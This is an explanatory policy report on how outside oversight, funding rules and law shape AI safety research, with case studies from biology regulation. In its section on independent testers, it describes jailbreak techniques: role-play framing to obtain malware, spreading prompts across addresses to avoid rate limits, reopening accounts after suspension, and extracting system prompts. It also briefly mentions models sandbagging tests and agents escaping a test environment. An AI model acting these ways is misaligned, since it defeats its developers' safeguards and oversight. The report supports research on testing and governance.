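# How External Oversight of AI Developers Affects Safety Research

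## What safety research needs and how outsiders control AI developers

External oversight of AI developers is control or scrutiny of AI companies by outsiders, such as legislators, government agencies, funders and independent evaluators. It is usually meant to protect the public, but it also affects how researchers can study the dangers of AI, because the companies own much of what those researchers need.

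The most relevant companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build such systems.

Safety research is work to find, measure or reduce the ways AI systems could cause serious harm. Some researchers test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Others look for "jailbreaks", techniques for getting a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. Still others work on training methods, build monitors to catch misbehaviour while a model is in use, or check whether a company follows its own safety rules. Many of these researchers work for developers, and the rest work at universities, nonprofits and government institutes.

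An outsider with an ordinary account can do only part of this work. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, and they already withhold some details that criminals could misuse. More capable models may also deliberately perform badly on tests, which makes their answers alone a poor guide to what they can do. Computing power and staff are also concentrated in the private sector. Hatheway (2026) reports in an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that nearly 80 percent of global AI computing power is privately owned and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

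### The five conditions

Safety research depends on access, freedom to publish, independent money, protection from reprisal, and time and compute.

Access means being able to work with a model and with the records that explain it. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had this access when they tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. Hatheway writes that companies frequently deny full access to models and training data to researchers who have no relationship with them.

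Researchers who have seen the evidence may still be unable to share it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, receives models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and publishes its findings, so it has at least some freedom to publish. Other researchers have had less freedom. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that developers have targeted some researchers for their work and instructed some to redact parts of their findings.

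Researchers are financially independent when their income does not come from the company they study. British taxpayers fund the UK institute. By contrast, employers choose and pay their own auditors under New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required those using certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post the result. METR falls somewhere in between because, according to Hatheway, the labs it works with give it credits for free use of their computing.

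Protection means that people can test a model or speak about its dangers without being sued, losing their account or losing their job. In software security, many companies run vulnerability-disclosure programmes that offer a safe harbour, a promise not to act against people who test in good faith. Security researchers still face legal attacks, so the promise does not always hold. AI has little comparable protection. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that people who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies.

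Time and compute are easy to overlook because an evaluation can go ahead without enough of either. *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*, from Architecture & Governance, recounts that METR spent "only three weeks" on its 2025 assessment of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models and warned that more thorough work would probably reveal more. By contrast, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts, which no outsider held, and found three similar incidents and later a fourth.

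Improving one condition for safety research can worsen another. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a study of evaluators who work inside a developer, describes publication terms that range from complete silence to a detailed report over which the evaluators keep editorial control. Developers may be more willing to let evaluators in when the terms are close to silence, so evaluators may have to choose between more access and more freedom to publish.

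### Who can enforce what

Outsiders have several kinds of control over developers, backed by very different sanctions. Researchers also govern themselves through codes, conference rules, moratoria and open letters.

| Form of control | Who enforces it | Usual sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Regulators and courts | Fines, court orders, damages |
| Government testing | The testing agency, as far as law or agreement allows | Under a voluntary agreement, little beyond an unfavourable finding |
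| Funding condition | The funder | Loss of the grant, contract or budget |
| Publication rule | A journal or publisher; a government where the rule is law | Rejection of the paper; legal penalties |
| Contract with an evaluator | Either party, if necessary in court | Damages, or an end to the work |
| Professional self-governance | Researchers and their associations | Exclusion, lost reputation, refusal to cooperate |

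Some of these sanctions fall on researchers rather than developers, as when a funder withdraws a grant or a journal rejects a paper. An evaluation contract may oblige the developer to open its records, but it may also contain a redaction right, which lets the developer remove information from the evaluator's report before publication. Brundage and colleagues observe that the terms of such contracts are rarely public and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

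At most laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot halt anything, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Even a law with fines may have little effect. New York City's Local Law 144 carries penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city agency in charge acts on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

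### How oversight creates demand for research

Requiring a test gives people a reason to develop it. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, created a market for algorithm auditors. For frontier models, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets requirements for external access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes levels of access to match those requirements, covering access to the model, information about it and the time allowed.

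Disclosure rules also give researchers material to study. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will assess and respond to severe risks, and both the EU code and Californian law now impose duties on developers when they revise these frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Under his strict standard, the developers' own accounts did not identify 64 percent of the material changes, and 75 percent of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment. The study cannot be credited entirely to the law, though. Twelve developers had published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, before either set of legal duties applied, and a researcher could have compared the versions without those duties.

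This kind of demand is limited to what the rule covers. Local Law 144 requires figures on race and gender but not age or disability, so an employer that wants only to comply has no reason to pay for anything else.

Economic theory gives qualified support to the idea that regulation raises safety effort. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a minimum safety level for products built on a general-purpose AI model does not reduce participants' investment in safety, though an overly strict one might drive the AI model's provider out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds, in another economic model, that weak rules can backfire if they bind only the firms that adapt a general-purpose system to a particular field. Standards that bind both those firms and the original developer do better. Both papers concern safety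 investment as a whole, which can include compliance staff as well as research.

### The incentive not to look for risks

Oversight can also punish discovery. A developer that must report a risk once it has found one can avoid the report by not looking.

In a hypothetical example, a developer is considering a $1 million test for a serious flaw in its new model. There is a 10 percent chance that the model has the flaw, and the test would certainly find it. Fixing the flaw before release would cost $10 million, while missing it would cost the developer $40 million in later lawsuits and lost business. If the law requires the developer to report the flaw, finding it would cost a further $30 million in delay and bad publicity.

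| Choice (all figures invented) | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% × $40m | $4m |
| Test, no duty to report | $1m + 10% × $10m | $2m |
| Test, duty to report | $1m + 10% × ($10m + $30m) | $5m |

Without the duty, the developer saves $2 million by testing, but the duty makes testing $1 million more expensive than not testing. If the flaw would also do $100 million of damage to other people, skipping the test costs them an expected $10 million.

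*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), the best-known formal treatment, predates frontier AI. It models a firm that can pay a cost k to learn h, the harm its product is likely to do. Buyers pay less for a product they think is dangerous. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Its silence makes buyers only somewhat suspicious, because they cannot tell a firm that is hiding bad results from one that never tested. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests must disclose bad results too. It then tests only if k is no more than E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), where π is its profit given the harm buyers expect and E denotes an average over the possible levels of harm. This difference is the firm's average profit when buyers know the truth minus its profit when they assume the average risk. It is smaller than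 the gain from testing with the option of silence, so fewer firms test.

Polinsky and Shavell find that the public benefits from seeing whatever information firms already have, but that mandatory disclosure can reduce testing, so either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall. An earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994), found that sellers who may stay silent gather too much information, and that mandatory disclosure is the better rule for them. The effect on testing also depends on liability. Under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless, mandatory disclosure can still discourage testing. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm it causes, the two disclosure rules are equivalent because buyers are sure of compensation and no longer care about the risk. It is doubtful how far this applies to frontier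 AI, since the people harmed may not be customers and a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

The most direct remedy is to require the test as well as the report. In the invented example, a penalty of more than $1 million for skipping the test would be enough. But regulators must know which test to demand, and Polinsky and Shavell doubt that they usually do. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues similarly for requiring documentation. Without such a requirement, developers have reason to suppress written evidence of danger, because courts may later use it against them.

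Lawmakers could also make reporting cheaper. In the example, the developer still tests despite the duty to report if reporting costs less than $20 million. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours for companies that disclose risks early. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses cases from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency lowers the liability of responsible developers. If so, the example's $30 million reporting cost is too high, at least for those developers.

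Evidence from New York suggests that some employers withhold unfavorable bias audits when the law requires them to publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, and after checking with the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports. Of 386 bias measurements in the published audits, only nine fell below the level that usually draws regulators' attention. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that breaks the law risks at most $547,500 a year in fines, while a discrimination case can cost far more. Withholding results is not quite the same as refusing to test, however. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing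 report does not prove a violation.

Anthropic, by contrast, searched its transcripts for incidents and disclosed those it found, at a time when the reach of the new state reporting duties was uncertain. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, it is "far from clear" that even the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, triggered those duties. But a rival's scandal had just made silence riskier than usual, and one company's conduct in such a month is weak evidence about ordinary incentives.

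### What would count as evidence

To show that oversight changed safety research, someone must estimate what researchers would have done without it. Counting evaluations or papers before and after a new law would not isolate the law's effect, because AI moves so quickly that new models, funding and staff would change the count in the same months. Comparing places with and without a law is also difficult, because the few frontier developers sell much the same models across borders, so a rule in California may change research in London.

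Documented cases, such as a contract clause or a closed account, can show that something happened, but not how often. Surveys can find what public records miss, including chilling effects, where people abandon lawful research because they fear the consequences. But surveys rely on respondents' memory and candour, and people with a grievance may be the most likely to reply.

Economists have been able to measure the effects of other AI policies more cleanly. Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 to estimate the short-term effects of losing access to AI, as the review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes. The ban was sudden and applied to one country, and they studied programmers' work, which leaves a record. Safety research is harder to measure because much of it stays inside companies, and a count of papers would give a trivial benchmark the same weight as a serious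 discovery.

Searches of the preprint literature in October 2026 found no causal study of how external oversight affects AI safety research. They did find theoretical models and descriptive work such as Zhu's, which measures how developers revise their frameworks but not whether the law changed that behaviour.

The available evidence comes in three grades. A measured effect is based on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. A documented event shows that a particular rule, contract or decision enabled or stopped a line of work at least once. An argument, even one as careful as Polinsky and Shavell's, gives a reason to expect an effect and usually indicates its direction, but not its size.

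## How biologists' voluntary moratorium became a funding rule

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments until scientists had discussed the dangers. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the field, made safety rules for such work a condition of its grants. The US government has since attached stricter conditions to riskier kinds of biology, and some of these conditions have delayed research meant to protect the public. The evidence is mostly documented events and researchers' accounts, and very little of it measures an effect.

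### From the Berg letter to the NIH guidelines

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, told a summer school in Sicily about his work on joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes Berg's recollection that about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards. Nobody could predict how the new molecules would behave inside a living organism. According to *Trust in Science*, scientists worried most about experiments with antibiotic resistance genes, bacterial toxins and DNA from viruses that can cause cancer.

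On 26 July 1974 Berg and his co-signers published a letter in *Science*, with versions in two other journals. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that the letter asked scientists to hold off on giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and on linking the genes of animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. The letter urged caution about joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids but did not ask anyone to stop. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered gene cloning, also signed, although they had more to lose than most from a delay. The moratorium was voluntary, so a scientist who ignored it risked little more than colleagues' disapproval.

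The letter also called for a meeting, which took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. More than 150 people came, mostly scientists, with some lawyers, physicians and journalists. Three working groups had assessed the hazards of plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the participants agreed on two principles: researchers should treat containment as an essential part of an experiment's design, and it should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They defined four levels of physical containment and recommended that scientists continue to defer some experiments. Most of the work the letter had halted could therefore resume under precautions.

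The scientists had decided everything themselves until 1976, when NIH issued guidelines and made its funding depend on following them. In a summary of its current rules, NIH (2026) still calls the guidelines a "term and condition of award". An institution that receives NIH support and works with recombinant DNA must register a biosafety committee with the agency and report serious accidents and violations within thirty days. If it breaks the rules, it can lose its funding. The guidelines don't apply to an institution without NIH support, however dangerous its experiments.

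NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from the late 1970s, as experience with the technique gave little support to the original fears. It could do so easily because a funder can change its own conditions without asking a legislature. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including natural disease agents, and cut requirements for low-risk work. The public has until 19 October to respond (*Request for Comment*, 2026). NIH would still enforce the new policy through grant conditions.

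### The H5N1 papers

The next big dispute was over publication. H5N1 avian influenza had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. They wanted to find genetic markers of transmissibility that health agencies could look for in wild viruses, so the experiments were a kind of safety research. The US government had funded both teams. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

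US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts with no power over either journal, to review the drafts. In December 2011 the board advised the US health department to request versions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board feared that a hostile government or group could use those details to start a pandemic worse than that of 1918, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, which calls the request unprecedented. Under the board's plan, researchers with a legitimate need would still receive the details.

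That plan proved unworkable. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised manuscripts, which had more information about how the altered viruses spread. In March the board reversed its advice, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Its members had come to think the work less dangerous than it first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the board also changed its advice because there was no good international system for passing the details to people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012.

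The researchers therefore lost some months but remained free to publish. Berns's account also suggests, however, that a restriction on publication needs an institution to decide who may see the withheld material and to take responsibility for that decision. AI has a similar gap, because there is no reliable channel for reporting jailbreaks.

Meanwhile, influenza researchers had begun a voluntary moratorium, which became the second to lead to a condition on grants. In January 2012 the papers' lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. One reason they gave for resuming was a December 2012 workshop where NIH had presented draft funding rules. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces every later US policy on enhanced pathogens back to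 the version of those rules that followed in February 2013.

The 2013 rules required officials above the funding agency to approve certain H5N1 experiments against seven criteria. Epstein thinks the most important was the first, which allowed researchers to create a virus only if nature could also produce it. If a virus could arise only in a laboratory, creating it would introduce the risk that the research was supposed to prepare for. Another criterion required that researchers expect to share the results widely. That moved the argument over publication from the journal to the grant application, before anyone had done the experiment. By 2017 the wording had changed from broad sharing to responsible communication, which left more room for withholding results.

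### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In 2014 US government laboratories reported that staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that they should have inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of influenza with H5N1. These accidents weakened the claim that the best laboratories could contain engineered pandemic viruses, although none involved such viruses. One group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively weighed the risks and benefits. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was essential and could be done safely.

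On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for a class of "gain-of-function" research. The term strictly covers any change that gives an organism a new or enhanced property, and Scharping (2017), in *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*, notes that it can be as simple as getting a vaccine strain to grow better. The pause applied to work that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air. The White House also encouraged scientists already doing such work, with or without federal money, to stop voluntarily. Some grant holders, however, received what they called "cease-and-desist" letters from NIH, according to a report carried by the radio station KBIA (2014).

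NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause, according to a question-and-answer sheet from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* puts the number of paused projects at 21.

Some of the paused projects had little to do with making a human virus more contagious. MERS, a coronavirus then new to the Middle East, does not make ordinary mice ill, so scientists could not use them to test vaccines and drugs against it. The virologist Ralph Baric was altering the virus to infect mice as severely as it infects people. The pause covered this work because mice are mammals. In an interview carried by WFDD, a reporter asked Baric whether he was making the virus more dangerous, and he replied, "If you're a mouse, the answer is probably yes". Kanta Subbarao, another virologist,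 also said that the pause had affected efforts to develop a small animal in which to study MERS.

NIH soon came to largely share the affected scientists' view of what the public would lose, although scientists whose grants have just stopped have an interest in stressing such losses. By late December 2014, it had approved a request to resume MERS experiments in mice, and Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland told reporters that his would continue (Clinical Leader, 2014). The terms of the pause let agency heads exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The pause seems to have delayed work on the MERS mouse by about two months.

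Other projects waited much longer. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. That took two symposia, a commissioned risk-benefit analysis, a report from the biosecurity board and then negotiations between agencies. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017. Two of the paused projects went to the new review in 2018 and were approved for funding after changes that reduced their risks and increased their benefits, but their researchers had lost more than three years.

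### The rules that followed

Each new policy needed a new definition of dangerous research. The definition could be too narrow and miss dangerous experiments, or too broad and cover work like Baric's.

| US policy | Research it covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 framework | Making H5N1 influenza transmissible among mammals through the air | Review against seven criteria |
| 2014 pause | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | No new federal money, except under a waiver |
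| 2017 framework | Enhancing a pathogen so that it is likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, with exemptions for surveillance and vaccine production | Review against eight criteria |
| 2024 policy | Enhancing a pathogen so that it is likely to spread uncontrollably and cause at least moderate disease, with no exemptions | Review against seven criteria |
| 2026 policy | Seven kinds of dangerous change to any biological agent, if serious harm to society could follow | No federal money; possible cases go to a review body |

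In the seven years of the 2017 framework, the health department reviewed only four proposals, including the two left over from the pause. It funded only the less risky parts of the third and rejected the fourth. In a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, so the low number of reviews may not mean that researchers had stopped proposing such work. Some respondents probably worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the term. Epstein concludes that either the respondents took the definition to be much wider than it was or most of the relevant research was escaping review, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

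A dispute over research in Wuhan shows how much depended on how officials read the definition. NIH had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that gave a bat coronavirus the spike proteins of other bat coronaviruses. The agency decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied, but it told the researchers to stop and report back if a new virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, by which he meant any work that made a virus more pathogenic. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, insisted that it was not, because he used the term for work that required the special review.

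The 2024 policy removed the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. The biosecurity board had argued that a scientist's purpose should not decide whether a proposal needs review, because a dangerous virus made for a good reason is just as dangerous. The policy also dropped the rule against creating pathogens that could not plausibly cause a pandemic on their own, which Epstein finds hard to explain. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That month Executive Order 14292 led to the suspension of federally funded research that could be "dangerous gain-of-function", and in July 2026 a new policy replaced the 2024 one.

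*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright. If a project might fall under the ban, a new review body must first advise whether it does. Researchers must attest in writing that they have checked their proposals, and each year the body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that report no concern. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise or report such a result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

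Those penalties weaken the incentive not to look for risks. A biologist under the 2026 policy gains less from ignorance than the firm in Polinsky and Shavell's model, because the government can also punish the biologist for failing to notice a risk. But cautious researchers may avoid permitted work that comes close to the definition.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. The government says in the policy that the rules do not prohibit essential medical products or countermeasures. Both are predictions, since the rules do not take full effect until mid-November 2026. A suspension is already in effect, however. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026),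 a notice dated 28 July, says that every project already flagged as potentially dangerous will remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Asilomar appeals to people who want AI researchers to act before a disaster. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* presents recombinant DNA as a precedent for shaping a technology early. MIRI, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, was more cautious and published a long case study by Katja Grace to check whether the familiar story of the biologists' foresight was true and to learn what it might teach people working on AI. Grace examines circumstances including the size of the field, commercial involvement, and the threat of lawsuits and legislation. Frontier AI differs most from the biology of 1975 in the first two, because companies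 now employ many of the leading researchers and compete to sell what they build.

NIH could enforce its guidelines only on institutions that wanted its money, whereas frontier AI developers raise theirs from investors and customers. Epstein points out that even in biology, the executive branch cannot control privately funded research without statutory authority, and none of the policies from 2012 to 2024 covered such research. The 2026 policy goes a little further by requiring institutions that take federal life sciences money to also look for dangerous work they fund from other sources and report it every year. But the drafters concede in a footnote that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

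Governments could similarly attach safety conditions to their contracts with AI companies. But a developer could refuse the conditions and give up the business far more easily than a university biology department could give up the grants it depends on.

A condition on research grants might even restrict the wrong people. In AI it would mainly bind university researchers, including many who study safety, rather than developers. Safety researchers also sometimes produce dangerous behaviour on purpose, for example by training a model to deceive so that they can test ways of detecting deception. If a funder defined forbidden work by its outcome, as the gain-of-function policies do, the definition could cover such experiments, just as those policies covered Baric's mouse. Exempting safety research would help, but biology's experience with exemptions is discouraging. The 2017 framework exempted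 work on surveillance and vaccines, and the government's own advisers later concluded that a good purpose was no reason to skip review. This is an argument by analogy, and a funder might avoid the problem by reviewing safety experiments quickly instead of exempting them.

The 2026 biology policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. The policy applies once a researcher proposes to make a dangerous design in the laboratory. A federally funded team may therefore build an AI model that designs pathogens, but another team needs a review before it can test one of those designs.

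Other critics object to who made the decisions in 1975. Lawyers and journalists attended Asilomar, but scientists called the meeting, chose its topics and wrote its conclusions. *Taking responsibility*, a Center for Genetics and Society essay for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, argues that this kind of self-government may win scientists autonomy in the short run but has ultimately bred distrust. The objection is stronger for AI companies, whose staff would be setting limits on products their employers sell. But the early recombinant DNA researchers knew more about the hazards than any regulator, and they warned of them before anyone is known to have been hurt.

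Biologists have found Asilomar hard to repeat. A fiftieth-anniversary summit in 2025 produced 27 separate "entreaties" on the governance of biotechnology (Rice University, *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*). *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025) counts the summit as a failure because the participants could not agree on a joint statement. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at the same site to discuss how AI affects nuclear and biological weapons. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which discusses that meeting, opens with Anthropic's decision that month to restrict public access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws. That decision, voluntary pauses in AI training and the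 rules of AI conferences are all self-imposed, as the 1974 letter was, but AI has no equivalent of NIH on which all the leading developers depend for money.

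## Legal risks for independent testers of AI models

Independent testers depend on the developers whose models they test. Most leading models run on the developer's own computers, so a tester needs an account, which the company can close. The company may also be able to sue the tester. Evaluators who work under contract can settle these matters in advance, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that their agreements include a safe harbour. Researchers who test a released model without an invitation have only the terms that every customer accepts.

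### From first prompt to publication

A doctoral student who wants to test whether a chatbot will help people write malware might first have to accept terms of service that bind her to a usage policy. That policy might forbid both asking for malware and trying to get round the model's safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking and much else that safety researchers do.

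An independent tester may ask a chatbot for malware, be refused, and then get it by putting the same request inside a role-play. This breaks the tester's contract with the AI company, which can then suspend the tester's account and might sue.

An independent tester may worry about breaking hacking law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, or to obtain information by exceeding authorised access. It also lets companies sue for some losses. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the law by holding that people with legitimate access to a database do not violate it merely by using that access for an improper purpose. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, says that a tester who sends prompts through her own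 account is arguably only breaching the terms of service. But it considers the position of AI testers unclear, because the Court did not decide whether a person must get past a technical barrier to break the law.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, which may include a chatbot's software. Copyright owners can sue, and wilful circumvention for commercial gain can be a crime. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights* (2024) concluded that jailbreak prompts probably do not count as circumvention, because the system appears to process them like any other prompt.

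Maya next writes a script to try thousands of variations and runs into a rate limit, a cap on how fast she can send prompts. She can slow the script down or send the prompts from several internet addresses. The Register thought neither was likely to violate section 1201.

The company's monitoring software then flags Maya's prompts, and the company suspends her account. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that a developer cannot tell a safety researcher from a criminal trying to exploit the same weakness. Maya loses her prepaid credit and a tool she needs for her other research. If she opens a second account with a new email address, she probably still does not violate section 1201, since most district courts have held that using valid login details is not circumvention. But she breaks the terms again, and the company has a more plausible argument under the CFAA that she lacks authorisation,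 because it has already suspended her. If she broke through the login system instead, section 1201 and other laws could apply.

One of Maya's prompts makes the chatbot reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its behaviour. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration told the Copyright Office that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt would be circumvention, but the Register of Copyrights thought this was unlikely to be the case.

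Last, Maya must decide whom to tell about the flaw. If she reports it to the company, she admits that she broke its terms. Publishing her prompts would let other researchers check her work, but it would also let criminals copy them. Longpre and colleagues describe no settled practice on whether to warn the company first or how much to publish, and say that some researchers share findings only with close contacts. In some places it is also a crime to generate certain images, even for a test, and a model that leaks personal information from its training data may expose a tester to European data protection law.

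### Suspensions and deterrence

Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Their most detailed case is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney banned him twice. He opened two more accounts and lost those too, along with his subscription fees, but he finished the project.

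In another case, the threat of suspension did limit the research. The U.S. Copyright Office describes *Masterkey*, a jailbreak study that left the Chinese company Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of its main experiment because Ernie worked better in Chinese than in English and repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. The researchers ran only a smaller test on Ernie, but they reported no suspensions when testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

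Deterrence is harder to establish. Longpre and colleagues report, from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, that researchers have an incentive to choose milder attacks, or to test text when images would be more provocative, because they do not know how companies will react. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who never began such research. Those people would be the clearest examples of a chilling effect, so the discussions cannot show how common that effect is.

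For the Mozilla study, Harrington and Vermeulen compared OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection, using company documents and interviews with researchers. They did most of the work in March and April 2024. They excluded Meta because anyone could download its Llama 2 model and test it without the company's involvement. Their evidence of suspensions came mainly from Longpre and colleagues, so it is not an independent count. They thought companies enforced their rules fairly rarely. Few of the companies had an adequate appeals process.

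The study also found that most of the companies did not make clear which version of a model was running, or keep that version stable. They could also change the filters around a model at any time, so a researcher might be unable to repeat a result. A promise not to sue would not remove this obstacle. Google did better, offering stable versions of its Gemini model and publishing the dates on which it would withdraw them.

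OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection let researchers apply for subsidised access. Anthropic took about four weeks to review an application and OpenAI four to six. Because the companies chose the recipients, they could favour research that suited their priorities or threatened them less commercially. OpenAI also gave $1.25 million in credits to a US government programme that supplies researchers with computing. Researchers could use these credits for safety research, but they could not use Anthropic's gift to the same programme for research on model safety. These schemes ease the shortage of money and compute, but a subsidy does not in itself protect researchers from suspension.

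*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford policy brief (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), reported that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection for independent testers. Most of its evidence comes from the same 2024 review of company policies, with some updates, so it is not independent confirmation either.

| Developer | Legal protection for testers, 2024 to early 2025 | Appeals process found in March 2024 |
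|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, "model issues research" and some academic safety research | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, with Anthropic as sole judge of good faith | No |
| Google | Security research, according to the Stanford brief; no explicit promise, according to the Mozilla study | No |
| Meta | Security research, with Meta as sole judge of good faith | No |
| Cohere | Permission for adversarial tests if testers disclose flaws properly, but no explicit legal promise | No |
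| Inflection | None found | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | Yes |

### Why security researchers have more protection

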